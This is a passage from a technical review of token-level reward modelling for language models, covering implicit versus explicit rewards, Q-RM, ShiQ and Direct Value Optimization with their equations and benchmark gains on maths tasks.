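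This could happen because an implicit score adds up the log probabilities of specific tokens, so training that raises the score of "Yes" need not raise the score of "Correct". An explicit model can score both alike if their internal representations are similar. Razin and colleagues reject another explanation, that implicit models struggle because they must be able to write a good response as well as recognise one. Their comparison concerns the scores of responses, not how a score is divided among tokens, but it still counts against the reply because it shows that a language model's architecture can make an implicit reward generalise worse.

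The Q-function reward model (Q-RM) of Chen, Yang and colleagues scores tokens with a separate network from the one that writes the responses. This network gives every token a score Z(s,a), and it is trained with the Bradley-Terry model on the average score of each response. The derivation starts from a softmax policy over these scores, whose logits match the optimal Q-values up to one number per state. It then makes two approximations, dropping a term that is small when the policy is nearly deterministic and replacing the highest scores along the two responses being compared with a single constant.

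With the second approximation, raising all the scores at one position in a preferred response lowers the loss, whereas it would not affect a softmax. Q-RM is therefore closer to an explicit reward model that scores every token than to a policy whose logits we read as Q-values. The state offsets do little harm when Q-RM trains a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, because PPO subtracts the average score in each state, which a value network learns.

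With a 70-billion-parameter scorer and a 3-billion-parameter policy, Q-RM raised average accuracy on maths problems by 5.85 points with PPO and 4.70 points with REINFORCE, compared with a reward model that scores only finished responses. The gains over an existing token-level reward model were 4.56 and 5.73 points respectively. Q-RM also reached its best performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in a twelfth of the training steps the response-level model needed. The response-level model was sometimes better at identifying which of two responses people preferred, but policies trained with it were weaker. Accuracy on whole responses, the usual test of a reward model, is therefore not enough to tell which model gives the more useful training signal.

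### Logits trained on a known reward

In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) start with a known reward, as is usual in reinforcement learning, and train the logits to become its Q-values. They first find that a pretrained model's logits are a poor starting point.

If the reward is zero and the policy is penalized for leaving the reference model, the best policy is the reference model itself, so training should change nothing. But the Bellman error of the reference logits at each position is V(s′) − V(s), which is zero at every position only if the soft value never changes. In the yes-or-no example, the soft value falls from 2.13 to 1.31 and then to 0 at the end, so the squared errors add up to 2.39. Training to reduce this error would change the offsets and would probably disturb a policy that was already optimal.

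ShiQ avoids this by subtracting the reference model's values from both sides of the Bellman equation. At temperature 1 and without discounting, the result is

Q(s,a) − Q_ref(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V_ref(s′)

where Q_ref and V_ref come from the reference logits. When the reward is zero, the reference logits satisfy this equation exactly. The change is potential shaping with the reference model's soft values as the potential, so it leaves the best policy alone. Clavier and colleagues prove that only one set of logits satisfies the equation for a given reward. Here the uniqueness is real, because the known reward and the reference logits together determine every offset.

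Many rewards for language models arrive only at the end of a response. An update that looks one step ahead passes such a reward back one token at a time, so a 500-token response would need about 500 updates before the reward affected the first token. ShiQ instead uses an equation that sums the rewards and log ratios from each position to the end. It also needs no target network, which would require keeping a third copy of a model with billions of parameters in memory.

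In a 5 × 5 grid world with a reward of 4 at an intermediate cell and 3 at the goal, only ShiQ consistently collected both rewards. The other two methods, DPO and contrastive policy gradient, learn from whole trajectories and missed the intermediate reward. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, ShiQ matched contrastive policy gradient on single responses and outperformed both methods on tasks with several rounds of function calls, where it could use the reward from each round.

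*Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also treats the model as a soft Q-function, but takes a whole reasoning step as the action. It estimates the value of each partial solution separately from the logits, using either a tree search that tries different continuations and checks their final answers or a separate value model. Training then fits the log ratio between the model and a reference model to r(s,a) + V̂(s′) − V̂(s), where V̂ is the estimated value. This is the same relation Rafailov and colleagues derived for DPO, with these estimates used as the values.

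After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved from 74.6 to 80.6 per cent on GSM8K, from 22.5 to 26.5 per cent on MATH, and from 23.5 to 27.9 per cent on AGIEval-Math, which is outside its training distribution. The method needs correct final answers but no human labels for individual steps. ShiQ also depends on a reliable reward model, which Clavier and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available in practice.
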